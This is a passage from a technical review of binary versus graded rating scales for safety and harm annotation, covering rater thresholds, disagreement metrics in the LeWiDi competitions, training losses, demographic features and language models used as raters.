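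But using one number per rater shifts all their thresholds up or down together. This can represent a strict rater, but not the difference between the extreme and central responders in the earlier example, who had the same average. Mishra and colleagues object more broadly that a common scale treats differences in perception as misfit or residual error. Their method avoids a common scale but needs a common reference, which also sets one standard for everyone.

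Extra terms can show where one severity per rater is not enough. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models fill in the hate speech questionnaire and placed them on the scale derived from human raters. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median human, but they were less ready than expected to say that a comment dehumanised a group or called for violence or genocide. In one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both humans and models saw violence, but 75% of humans and only 11% of models saw a call for genocide. The models' thresholds also varied with the targeted group. A general habit of choosing high or low points would not produce these differences.

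Rasch models can also show whether raters use the points in order. If the threshold for "strongly agree" is lower than the threshold for "agree", then "agree" is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment. The language models' thresholds were out of order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Their Krippendorff's alpha on the violence question was still 0.758, so good agreement does not prove that every point on a scale is useful. Human raters had caused a similar problem earlier, and the dataset's creators reduced the genocide question from five answers to two.

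### Different levels, similar rankings

Raters can use different parts of a scale and still rank items in nearly the same order, as they did in *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026). Four annotators with experience of disability rated the harmfulness, from 1 to 5, of 175 prompts written to test chatbots for disability-related harms. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but their rankings of the twelve harm categories had a correlation of 0.99, which allows only one or two swaps between neighbouring categories.

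Different thresholds would produce this pattern, but so would a general difference in how much harm the annotators perceived. The correlation is also between category averages, each based on 10 to 32 prompts, so the annotators may have ranked individual prompts quite differently. Krippendorff's alpha for the harmfulness ratings was 0.632. Alpha falls when one rater scores consistently higher than another, so such gaps probably account for some of the measured disagreement.

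The annotators also graded each prompt as mild, moderate or severe on three dimensions: how urgently it needed a response, its legal consequences and the harm to a person. Alpha was between 0.43 and 0.56. They gave chatbot responses a binary label, harmful or safe, and the average Cohen's kappa was only 0.31.

The alphas measure agreement on prompts, while the kappa measures agreement on three chatbots' replies to them, so comparing them doesn't show that the graded format produced better agreement. Kim and colleagues found that a prompt's severity explained only about 1% of the variance in whether the response was harmful. All four annotators rated every prompt, but only two labelled each response, and alpha and kappa are different coefficients.

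Harmful responses were also in the minority, which lowers kappa. The two annotators agreed on 73% of the responses, and based on the published counts, they would have agreed on about 61% by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.72, probably across pairs of annotators. Some annotators seem to have been stricter than others with prompts. If they differed as much with responses, two annotators with similar thresholds would agree far more often than a strict annotator and a lenient one.

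## Scoring predictions of disagreement on each scale

Some researchers train models to predict disagreement among raters, because a model that gives each item a single label can't show how raters will divide over it. The rating format affects how researchers score these predictions.

### Two targets and four metrics

A model can predict either of two targets. A soft-label prediction gives the share of raters who will choose each answer. An individual-label prediction gives the answer each rater will choose, usually based on that person's earlier ratings or background. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025), the overview of a competition in predicting disagreement, uses a different metric for each combination of target and rating format.

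| Target | Binary labels | Ordinal labels |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance |
| Individual labels | Error rate | Normalised absolute distance |

All four are 0 for a perfect prediction, and a model's score is its average over all items. Manhattan distance adds up the errors in the predicted shares:

Manhattan distance = sum over all answers of |predicted share − raters' share|

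Wasserstein distance also counts how far apart the answers are. It is the least amount of probability, multiplied by the number of points it must move, that turns the prediction into the raters' distribution. On a 0-to-K scale, let pₖ be the share of raters who answered k or higher and qₖ the model's prediction of that share. To correct the prediction, a probability of |qₖ − pₖ| has to cross the cut-off at k, and probability that moves one point crosses one cut-off. Therefore:

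Wasserstein distance = |q₁ − p₁| + |q₂ − p₂| + … + |q_K − p_K|

Each term is the error an analyst would get after recoding both the ratings and the prediction as binary at that cut-off. Ordinal disagreement is a sum of binary disagreements for the same reason.

For individual labels, the error rate is the share of raters whose answer the model got wrong. Normalised absolute distance gives partial credit for near misses:

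normalised absolute distance = average over raters of |predicted rating − actual rating| / K

The published formula also multiplies by 100, but the published scores are fractions.

### Two wrong predictions

Suppose raters split evenly between 0 and 1 on a 0-to-4 scale. Model X predicts an even split between 0 and 2, and model Y predicts an even split between 0 and 4.

| | Shares for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Shares at or above 1, 2, 3, 4 | Error at each cut-off | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
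|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | | | |
| Model X | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Model Y | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Model Y predicts that half the raters will see the most severe harm, but nobody saw more than a little. Model X's prediction for the same half is only one point off. Manhattan distance gives both models the same score because it ignores the order of the answers, while Wasserstein distance is three times as high for Y.

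Recoding can also hide the difference between the models. With a cut-off of 2, every rating becomes "safe" but both models predict an even split, so the models are equally wrong. With a cut-off of 1, both models are exactly right. Only cut-offs of 3 and 4 show that Y is worse.

The soft label also leaves out which raters gave which answer. Suppose five of ten raters gave a 0 and the other five gave a 1. If X predicts a 0 for the first five and a 2 for the others, its normalised absolute distance is 0.125. If it swaps those predictions, the distance rises to 0.375 but its predicted soft label stays the same. Similarly, a binary model can predict an even split perfectly while getting every rater's answer wrong.

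With only two answers, an error in the predicted "unsafe" share causes an equal error in the "safe" share. Manhattan distance counts both errors and Wasserstein distance counts one, so Wasserstein distance is exactly half of Manhattan distance. The two rank predictions identically, and Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, call them "exactly equivalent" on binary data, but the factor of two matters when comparing scores across papers. Ruiz and colleagues report a baseline of 0.26 on the competition's binary training data, while the official baseline on the test data is 0.518. They probably used the halved version, in which case their best method's score of 0.24 would be about 0.48 on the official scale.

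### The Learning with Disagreements task

The competition, Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), has had three editions. *SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues) describes the first, which covered language and image datasets. Its organisers scored predictions of a single correct label with F1, a standard accuracy measure, and predictions of soft labels with cross-entropy. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, which was closer to safety work. It covered hate speech, misogyny, abuse of chatbots and offensive language, all with binary labels, and cross-entropy became the main metric.

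The 2023 results show why a single correct label is a poor target for contested items. When raters were closely divided, the systems' labels were wrong 46% of the time, barely better than chance. The organisers had also assigned the "correct" label at random when the vote was tied.

Cross-entropy is also flawed, because a perfect prediction on one item can score worse than an imperfect prediction on another. For each answer, it multiplies the share of raters who chose it by the logarithm of the predicted share, then adds the results and reverses the sign. Lower scores are better, but a perfect prediction scores 0 only if the raters are unanimous. If they split evenly between two answers, a perfect prediction scores 0.69, while predicting 90% for an answer that every rater chose scores 0.11.

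Leonardelli and colleagues warned in 2023 that scores from different datasets aren't comparable, because the score of a perfect prediction depends on how often raters agreed. The best scores were nearly equal, at 0.469 on ArMIS (Arabic tweets judged for misogyny) and 0.472 on MD-Agreement (English tweets judged for offensiveness). But based on the agreement rates in each dataset, a perfect prediction would score about 0.22 on ArMIS and 0.34 on MD-Agreement, so the best ArMIS system was almost twice as far from perfect.

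Cross-entropy also penalizes confident errors very heavily. If a model gives an answer zero probability and one rater chooses it, cross-entropy is infinite, so the software replaces zero with a tiny number. The penalty then depends on which number the programmer picked. The official baseline, which always predicted the majority label with certainty, scored 8.908 on ArMIS. Predicting an even split for every item would have scored 0.69. Four of the 23 teams beat the official baseline but would have lost to the even split.

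According to Leonardelli and colleagues, *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (Rizzi and colleagues, 2024) showed that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan and Euclidean distance suit binary labels better. It also found that the metrics it studied did not allow fair comparisons with more than two classes. The 2025 organisers, who included Rizzi, responded by choosing metrics to fit each format.

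### How the 2023 edition recoded ConvAbuse

One of the 2023 datasets had ordinal ratings before it was made binary. For *ConvAbuse* (2021), Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser had eight gender studies students rate what users said to chatbots. The scale ran from 1 (non-abusive) through 0 (ambiguous) and −1 (impolite or mildly offensive) to −3 (overt incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination).

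The 2023 overview lists ConvAbuse as having two labels and doesn't mention any conversion. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) explains that the negative ratings were converted to "abuse" and the rest to "no abuse", because scores on binary and multi-label datasets may not be comparable. Two members of the iLab team had helped to create ConvAbuse and organise the competition, so their account is reliable.

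The conversion made the four datasets uniform, but it counted "ambiguous" as "no abuse" and treated impolite remarks the same as incitement. The scoring therefore did not reward a model for predicting how severe raters would find the abuse. The annotators also seem to have agreed less about severity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46) than about whether a remark was abusive (0.69), although coefficients from different formats are not strictly comparable.

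### Results of the 2025 edition

The 2025 edition added ordinal ratings and the task of predicting individual annotators' labels. Its datasets cover irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference (whether one statement follows from another), so the results don't directly show how well systems predict disagreement over safety.

| Dataset | Answers | Items | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo (irony) | yes or no | 18,778 | about 5 |
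| VariErr NLI (inference) | one or more of three categories | 500 | up to 4 |
| CSC (sarcasm) | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4 to 6 |
| Par (paraphrase) | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |

The organisers provided a random baseline and a constant baseline. The constant baseline gave every item the same soft label, or gave each rater the label that person used most often. Each cell in the next table lists the best score, the constant baseline's score and the random baseline's score, in that order.

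| Dataset | Soft labels | Individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo | Manhattan: 0.422, 0.518, 0.687 | Error rate: 0.289, 0.316, 0.499 |
| VariErr NLI | Manhattan: 0.233, 0.595, 0.676 | Error rate: 0.124, 0.345, 0.497 |
| CSC | Wasserstein: 0.746, 1.170, 1.543 | Absolute distance: 0.156, 0.239, 0.352 |
| Par | Wasserstein: 0.983, 3.231, 3.350 | Absolute distance: 0.080, 0.362, 0.367 |

For inference, where raters could choose several categories, the organisers averaged each metric over the three categories.

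The Opt-ICL team came first overall on both targets by giving a language model examples of each rater's earlier answers. The top three teams all built their soft labels from predictions for individual raters. Vitsakis and colleagues had also predicted individual raters in 2023, with a much smaller model, and came 20th. As they argued, the metrics of the time gave no credit for representing minority views, but their model also had much less data per rater than the method was designed for.

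The paraphrase test set has only 50 items, and the top three soft-label scores on it (0.983, 1.120 and 1.200) don't differ significantly. Raters in the paraphrase and inference datasets had also written explanations of their answers, and the leading systems used explanations as input. Some of the large improvement over the baselines on those datasets may therefore come from text that a developer would not have for a new item. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new raters.

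### Why scores do not carry over between formats

The simplest obstacle to comparing scores is that their ranges differ. Manhattan distance can reach 2 regardless of the number of answers, while Wasserstein distance can reach 4 on a 0-to-4 scale and 10 on the paraphrase scale. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents direct comparisons across datasets.

Rescaling does not make binary and ordinal scores fully comparable. Suppose a model's average errors at the four cut-offs of a 0-to-4 scale are 0.10, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. Its Wasserstein distance is 0.24. After recoding at a cut-off of 2, its Manhattan distance is 0.16, so the same predictions look better in binary form. Dividing each score by its maximum gives 0.06 for the ordinal version and 0.08 for the binary one, which makes the binary form look worse. Few raters used the top of the scale, so the model made only small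 errors there, and these lowered the ordinal average.

The baselines also differ, so the percentage by which a score falls below its baseline is more informative than the raw score. The best soft-label score was 70% below the constant baseline for paraphrase, 36% below it for sarcasm and 19% below it for irony. These percentages don't show that ordinal disagreement is easier to predict, because the same four people rated all the paraphrase data, while 506 people rated the irony data.

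Scoring is also difficult because nobody knows the true soft label. With three raters, the share who say "unsafe" can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. If half of all potential raters would call an item unsafe and five of them rate it, a model that predicts 50% will still have an average Manhattan distance of 0.375 from the observed labels. The irony items had about five raters each, so much of the winning score of 0.422 may be sampling noise that no model could remove.

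When few people rate each item, Manhattan distance can also give a better score to a model that ignores a small minority. Suppose 10% of potential raters would call an item unsafe, and five people rate it. A model that predicts the correct 10% has an average distance of 0.24, but a model that predicts no "unsafe" answers has a lower average of 0.20 because, 59% of the time, none of the five raters says "unsafe". This is a serious flaw if the purpose is to keep minority views visible, and Wasserstein distance shares it because it also adds up absolute errors.

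Cross-entropy does not favor predictions that ignore the minority, since its average is lowest when the prediction matches the true shares. The soft Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted shares, does not favor them either. In this example, it averages 0.036 for the correct prediction and 0.056 for the one that ignores the minority. It also stays finite when a model assigns zero probability to an answer that somebody gives, so it is sensible to report it alongside the distances. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports it with Manhattan distance.

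### Making a fair comparison

To compare a model that predicts ordinal ratings with one that predicts binary labels, researchers have to score both on the same items, raters and scale. The scale has to be binary, because researchers can add up the predicted shares for five answers on either side of a cut-off, but they can't recover five shares from a single "unsafe" share. If the binary model was trained on recoded ratings, they can train one version for each cut-off. If it was trained on answers to a separate safe-or-unsafe question, they should score both models against those answers and choose the ordinal model's cut-off on data they don't use for scoring.

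Evaluators should also compare the predicted shares with the raters' actual shares, rather than reduce each to a majority label. If 48% of raters say "unsafe" and a model predicts 52%, the majority labels differ, so an error of four percentage points counts as a wrong prediction. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023), which does not concern safety data, warns that converting labels from a wider scale to binary can make predictions look worse than they are.

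The table below compares two models on hypothetical data with 32 raters per item. Each number is the average error in the predicted share of ratings at or above the cut-off, measured against a random half of the raters. The last row uses the other half's share as the prediction.

| Prediction | Cut-off 1 | Cut-off 2 | Cut-off 3 | Cut-off 4 | Sum (Wasserstein) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
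| Model P | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Model Q | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Other half of the raters | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

P is better than Q at predicting who will see any harm, but worse at predicting who will see severe harm. At the top two cut-offs, P is hardly better than predicting a constant. Reporting only the results for a cut-off of 2 would hide this difference, because P and Q score nearly equally there.

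The constant should be a strong one. For absolute errors, the best constant at each cut-off is the median of the items' shares in the training data, not the mean. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a constant near 0.5 also does well on contested items, because the raters' shares there are close to 0.5. This matters for safety datasets whose creators deliberately selected contested items.

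The other half of the raters provides a practical ceiling on performance, but a very good model could exceed it. If a large population is evenly split on an item, the shares in two random groups of 16 raters will differ by 0.14 on average, while a model that predicts the true share will be off by only 0.10. The method also needs many raters per item. It would work for DICES or DIVE, but four raters per item would leave only two in each half.

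A metric can favour a model trained to minimise it. In 2025, the PromotionGo team tied for first place on irony soft labels after training its system on absolute errors, which Manhattan distance measures. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) therefore adds measures that none of its models were trained on. One is the correlation between the entropy of a model's predictions and the entropy of the raters' labels, which shows whether the model identifies the items that raters disagree on.

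Entropy is a poor choice for ordinal ratings, though, because it ignores the order of the answers. The raters in the earlier example, model X and model Y all have an entropy of 1 bit, so both wrong predictions would count as perfect. The average distance between two ratings does take order into account, and it is 0.5 for the raters, 1 for X and 2 for Y. Correlating the predicted and actual distances across items would test whether a model can identify the contested items.

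## How models trained on binary and ordinal labels compare

Developers can use some of the same distances to train a model. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. The rating format limits which losses developers can use, and the loss they choose affects how much the model learns about disagreement.

### Training losses

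Binary cross-entropy is the usual loss for two answers. If a share p of the raters say "unsafe" and the model predicts q, then:

binary cross-entropy = −[p · ln(q) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)]

The loss is lowest when q equals p. Averaging it over ten raters' individual labels gives the same number as calculating it once from the share who answered "unsafe". A model can therefore learn about disagreement from binary labels if the developer keeps all of them, but a majority vote removes that information. For the fasting advice, training on the individual labels pushes the model's prediction towards 40% unsafe, while training on the majority label pushes it towards 0%.

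With more than two answers, developers can use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the predicted shares qₖ with the soft label pₖ:

KL divergence = sum over all answers of pₖ · ln(pₖ / qₖ)

KL divergence between the raters' answers and the model's predictions equals cross-entropy minus the entropy of the raters' answers. Training doesn't change that entropy, so both losses train the model in the same way. Neither loss uses the order of the answers on the rating scale.

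Two other losses, earth mover's distance (also called Wasserstein distance) and cumulative cross-entropy, account for the order of the ratings. Cumulative cross-entropy applies binary cross-entropy at each cut-off and adds up the results, so it treats a five-point scale as four binary problems, and a scale with K levels as K − 1.

Suppose again that raters split evenly between 0 and 1 on a 0-to-4 scale. Model S moves a quarter of the ratings from 1 to 2, and model T moves a quarter from 1 to 4. The cumulative figures give the amount by which each model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss.

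| | Predicted shares for 0 to 4 | KL divergence | Binary cross-entropy, cut-off 2 | Earth mover's distance | Cumulative cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model S | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Model T | 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0, 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

KL divergence and the single binary loss penalise the two errors equally. The other two penalise T three times as much, so training with them favours mistakes that are close to the ratings.

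### Recoded and graded labels on the same comments

Zhang and Çöltekin compared these losses on three datasets. The first has about 35,800 posts that raters marked as offensive, not offensive or "maybe", with an average of four ratings each. The second has 5,990 comments from Measuring Hate Speech, with about 11 ratings each. The third is the toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues, scored from 0 to 4.

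Every model had the same architecture and took its input from the same small sentence encoder. The binary baseline learned the share of ratings above the midpoint (3 or 4 on the toxicity scale, and only the top answer on the three-point scales). Four other models learned the full distribution of ratings, and one learned to predict the variance directly. Each cell below gives the mean squared error in the predicted variance, then the rank correlation between predicted and actual variance. Zhang and Çöltekin averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

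| Training target and loss | Offensive language | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary share, cross-entropy | 0.218, 0.344 | 0.275, 0.435 | 2.203, 0.290 |
| Variance | 0.195, 0.389 | 0.197, 0.424 | 1.005, 0.308 |
| Graded shares, earth mover's distance | 0.227, 0.393 | 0.216, 0.454 | 1.179, 0.307 |
| Graded shares, earth mover's distance plus error in the mean | 0.206, 0.386 | 0.197, 0.445 | 1.087, 0.303 |
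| Graded shares, cumulative cross-entropy | 0.248, 0.371 | 0.204, 0.449 | 1.056, 0.306 |
| Graded shares, KL divergence | 0.251, 0.372 | 0.206, 0.445 | 1.061, 0.298 |

On the toxicity data, the binary baseline's error is roughly double that of the other models, but much of the gap may come from the difference in units. The variance of a 0-or-1 label can't exceed 0.25, while that of a 0-to-4 rating can reach 4, or 4.8 with five raters and the unbiased formula that Zhang and Çöltekin used for the actual ratings. They don't say how they calculated the baseline's variance or whether they rescaled it.

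Even a perfect binary model would do badly on this measure. Suppose five raters give a comment 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, which have a variance of 1.3. One rating in five is above the midpoint, so a perfect binary model predicts 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.16. The squared error between the two variances is 1.30. Rescaling the binary labels from 0 and 1 to 0 and 4 multiplies the binary variance by 16, to 2.56, and the squared error becomes 1.59. Both errors are larger than the average error of any model trained on graded ratings.

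Rank correlation avoids the problem of units, because rescaling the predictions doesn't change their ranking. The toxicity baseline scored 0.290 and the others scored 0.298 to 0.308. Zhang and Çöltekin don't report how much the correlations varied between splits, so the gap may be no larger than that variation. The gap was clearest on offensive language, where the baseline scored 0.344 and the others scored 0.371 to 0.393. On hate speech, the baseline ranked comments slightly better than the model that predicted variance directly.

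They also tested whether the models could identify items with any disagreement. On the toxicity data, all six had an F1 of about 0.92. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that have disagreement) and recall (the share of items with disagreement that are flagged). About 85% of the toxicity comments have some disagreement, so a model that flags every comment has a precision of 0.85, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2 × 0.85 / 1.85 = 0.92. The score is therefore no evidence that any of the models can tell comments with disagreement from those without it.

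A model that learns the full distribution of ratings can overestimate disagreement when the text contains too little information to predict them. Suppose everyone rates one comment 0 and everyone rates another 4, but the model can't distinguish them. Its best prediction for each is an even split between 0 and 4, with a variance of 4, although the raters agreed completely on both comments. A model trained to predict the variance directly would correctly predict 0 for both. This may be why direct prediction had the lowest or joint-lowest error on every dataset. The models also underestimated opposition on the most divisive items, predicting an opposition index of only about 0.4 where the true value was close to 1.

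The comparison covers only one small encoder, and a stronger one might learn more from graded labels. All the binary labels were recoded from ratings, so the results don't show how models trained on answers to a yes-or-no question would perform.

### Rater demographics with and without a middle answer

Another way to predict disagreement is to give the model the raters' demographic details. Cai and Zafarani measured how much this helps under different conditions. They made 1,400 random training and test splits of the Measuring Hate Speech dataset and trained two simple classifiers on each, one with the text alone and one with the text and the demographic details. The gain is the difference between the two classifiers' AUROCs.

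With three answer options, the gain was larger when the test comments had more disagreement (r = 0.259). After Cai and Zafarani deleted the "unclear" ratings, that correlation fell to 0.012. They conclude that finer measurement makes demographic information more useful, because much of the variation between raters was in the "unclear" answers.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Cai and Zafarani describe their analysis as descriptive rather than causal, and a correlation of 0.259 accounts for about 7% of the variation in the gain. The 1,400 splits also reuse the same comments, so they aren't independent trials. In a regression for the three-answer task, test disagreement predicted the gain after adjusting for training disagreement, training size and demographic overlap, but the four factors together explained 19% of the variation. Cai and Zafarani did not report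 the same regression for the binary task.

It is also unclear what the 0.012 measures. Cai and Zafarani attribute it to the compression of disagreement from removing the middle answer. But according to the caption of their binary-task plot, they calculated disagreement from the original three answers. If the correlation uses the same figures, the disagreement measure was never compressed, and the change must come from the labels the classifiers had to predict.

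Disagreement in the training data correlated more strongly with the gain in the binary task (−0.885) than in the task with three answers (−0.315). A few unusual splits may strongly influence the binary figures, though. The number of training comments had an ordinary correlation of 0.702 with the gain but a rank correlation of only 0.206, and a gap like this is a typical sign of outliers.

Cai and Zafarani then built a model that predicts from the text and uses demographics to adjust the prediction, mainly when it is uncertain. Using BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets, they raised AUROC from 0.871 to 0.874 on Measuring Hate Speech and from 0.716 to 0.757 on POPQUORN. The gains came mostly from comments that raters disagreed on strongly, and the adjustment could make predictions worse where all raters agreed. Adding demographic details to the prompts of three language models, with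 no further training, lowered AUROC in five of six tests.

All of these models were trained and tested on binary labels, so the results can't show what was lost in recoding. The larger gain on POPQUORN doesn't show an advantage of its original five-point scale either. POPQUORN has only 1,050 training comments, which weakens the text-only model, and its test raters also appear in the training data. With 262 raters, a combination of age, race, gender and education may nearly identify one person, which would let the model learn that person's threshold. In the Measuring Hate Speech test data, both the comments and the raters were new.

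### Averaging many binary answers

Binary answers can also provide a graded measure of an item's perceived harm if enough people rate it. Suppose raters' thresholds for "unsafe" are spread evenly between 20 and 80 on a 0-to-100 range of perceived harm. Then 25% of raters would call an item at 35 unsafe, 50% would call an item at 50 unsafe, and 75% would call an item at 65 unsafe. The share of "unsafe" answers therefore rises with perceived harm.

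This works only where raters' thresholds differ. Everyone would label items at 85 and 100 "unsafe", so the share can't show which is worse. The share is also imprecise when there are few raters. When raters split evenly on an item, the share's standard error is about 0.06 with 81 raters and 0.17 with nine.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, used such shares to test when demographic information helps language models predict each rater's answer. They reduced the ratings in DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN to 0 or 1, without stating the cut-offs. They gave the models either the text alone, the text with the rater's demographic profile, or both with an instruction to reason about how the profile might affect that person's reading. The table gives averages over the three datasets for nine models that received instructions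 but no extra training.

| Version | Individual answers: balanced accuracy | All raters: F1 of the majority label | All raters: squared error in the share | All raters: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.587 | 0.384 | 0.191 | 0.434 |
| With profile | 0.589 | 0.389 | 0.132 | 0.526 |
| With profile and reasoning | 0.588 | 0.394 | 0.128 | 0.543 |

Profiles made almost no difference when predicting individual answers. They seemed to help much more when predicting the share across all raters, but mainly on the continuous metrics. The improvement for demographic group averages was in between, with squared error dropping from 0.263 to 0.230 when the model saw the profile.

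Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each answer is the sum of a baseline for the item, a shift linked to the rater's demographics, and a personal remainder that demographics can't predict. Averaging n answers divides the variance of the remainder by n. For an evenly divided item, that variance is at most 0.25 for one answer and about 0.003 for the average of 81. If demographic information corrects an error of 0.1 in the prediction, the squared error falls by 0.01, which is hard to detect when the variance is 0.25 but easy when it is 0.003.

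Averaging may also have favoured the versions with profiles because their answers could differ between raters. The models always chose the most likely next word, so a model given only the text should give the same answer for every rater, making its predicted share either 0 or 1. If the true share is 0.4 and the model answers "no" for everyone, the squared error is 0.16. If it answers "yes" for a fifth of the raters, the error is 0.04, even if it picks the wrong fifth. Varying the answers between raters can therefore reduce the error even when the variation has nothing to do with the raters' views.

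Wang and colleagues' results for BERT, an older and much smaller language model, support this concern. BERT gives a probability as well as a yes-or-no answer, so both can be compared with the raters' share.

| BERT trained on | Squared error, averaged yes-or-no answers | Squared error, predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.122 | 0.059 |
| Individual labels | 0.120 | 0.029 |
| Individual labels and written profiles | 0.088 | 0.030 |

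Profiles reduced the error of the averaged yes-or-no answers by about a quarter but did not improve the probabilities. Keeping the individual labels instead of a majority vote halved the error of the probabilities but hardly changed the averaged answers. In this comparison, converting a model's predictions into yes-or-no answers made profiles appear to help and hid the benefit of keeping individual labels.

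The larger language models also estimated the share directly, as a number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Profiles lowered the squared error of these estimates from 0.065 to about 0.050 without extra training, and from 0.045 to about 0.037 with it. But those errors were calculated after averaging a model's estimates for dozens of raters, and averaging tends to reduce error anyway. For single estimates, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant. A control with shuffled profiles would show how much of the gain depends on matching each profile to the right person. Cai and Zafarani ran this control in their own study and found that shuffled profiles slightly lowered AUROC.

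### Grading scales for language models as raters

Language models increasingly replace human raters, and developers must also choose a rating scale for them. In *Annotation alignment*, an early test, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to rate the safety of DICES conversations. They compared the models' ratings with the share of people who had called each conversation unsafe.

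They chose the scale using 200 conversations from DICES-990. Model ratings from 1 to 5 correlated better with the human share than binary model ratings did, even though the people had answered binary questions. A seven-point scale brought no further improvement.

Part of the advantage comes from how correlation is calculated. Suppose the human shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a model sorts the conversations perfectly into equal groups. Its correlation with the shares can't exceed 0.87 with two groups, 0.98 with five, or 0.99 with seven. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from moving beyond a binary rating, and going from five points to seven could add almost nothing.

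GPT-4o's five-point ratings still did better than its binary labels after Movva and colleagues recoded them to two values at a cut-off of 3, so the number of values on the scale doesn't fully explain the difference. The binary prompt may have led the model to use a less useful cut-off, since labels that put nearly all conversations in one category give little information about how those conversations differ.

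On the 350 conversations of the main test, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with the human share, or 0.47 after recoding. When the model first wrote a one-sentence analysis, the correlations rose to 0.61 and 0.59, narrowing the gap between scales from 0.09 to 0.02. With the analysis, the recoded ratings, which are the "binary" results in the main comparison, matched the group average better than about four in five individual raters did.

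A finer scale can't remove a difference in standards between a model and human raters. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations as safe that most people had called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given seemingly harmless advice on health, law, money or relationships. These models are now several generations old, so the result is a reason to test the scale with a current model, but it doesn't show which scale to use.

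In a related comparison, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's direct estimate of the share of people who would find a text offensive was more accurate than the average of its yes-or-no predictions for individual raters. The direct estimates had squared errors of 0.037 to 0.065, compared with 0.075 for the best average. Without profiles, however, the models overestimated consensus. They put the share below 0.1 for 37% of items, when it was that low for only 17%.

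More detailed scales didn't help with every question. Wang and colleagues allowed models only three answers about the effect of a rater's demographics (less offensive, no difference or more offensive) because the models' estimates of the effect's size were unstable. Models given a profile but no reasoning step still answered "no difference" in the vast majority of cases. Sachdeva and Boudol found that language models used some answers out of order, which is another reason to check that each point on a model's scale carries information.

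### What a decisive comparison would need

To find out which format trains better models, researchers could use the experiment proposed earlier, which randomly splits one rater pool between a graded and a binary question. They would also need to recode the graded answers as binary to make a third set of labels. Comparing models trained on the graded and recoded labels, as Zhang and Çöltekin did, would show what recoding loses. Comparing models trained on the recoded labels with models trained on the separate binary answers would show whether the question raters are asked affects the model.

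The binary and graded training sets should take the same amount of rater time to collect. If a graded answer takes 20% longer, raters can give 12 binary ratings in the time they need for 10 graded ones, and the extra ratings may make up for some of the missing detail. Researchers should decide in advance whether to use them for more raters per item or for more items, because the two choices help a model in different ways.

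Every model should then be tested on the same unseen items, with new raters answering both binary and ordinal questions about each item. A test in only one format would favour the models trained on that format. For models trained on binary labels, the predicted share would need to be converted to a graded rating or a variance, using a conversion fitted on separate data. Without this conversion, the test would have the same problem with units as the toxicity results.

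Rescaling model errors is not enough to make the formats comparable, just as it isn't for the distances used for scoring. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets with binary or graded labels, and divided each squared error by the square of the scale's range. Under this metric, a model that always predicts the mean has an error of 0.25 if binary answers are evenly split, but 0.125 if ratings are spread evenly over five points. This difference would distort a comparison between formats, but it doesn't affect their main finding, that algorithms are less accurate at predicting raters who often disagree with others, because they compared raters within each dataset.

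The test would also have to be large. On the toxicity data, the rank correlations for the binary baseline and the best alternative differed by less than 0.02. With 1,000 test items, about the size of DIVE, a correlation near 0.3 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Testing all models on the same items would give more precise estimates of the differences between them, but detecting a gap that small would probably still require several thousand items and repeated training runs.

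## Choosing a format, a number of raters and a cut-off

Without a randomised comparison of formats on safety content, designers have to rely on survey research, statistics and practical experience. Survey research has measured how long people take to answer, and statistics shows how much information a coarser answer loses. Practitioners have firm opinions about formats, but some of these lack supporting data.

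### The case for a binary question

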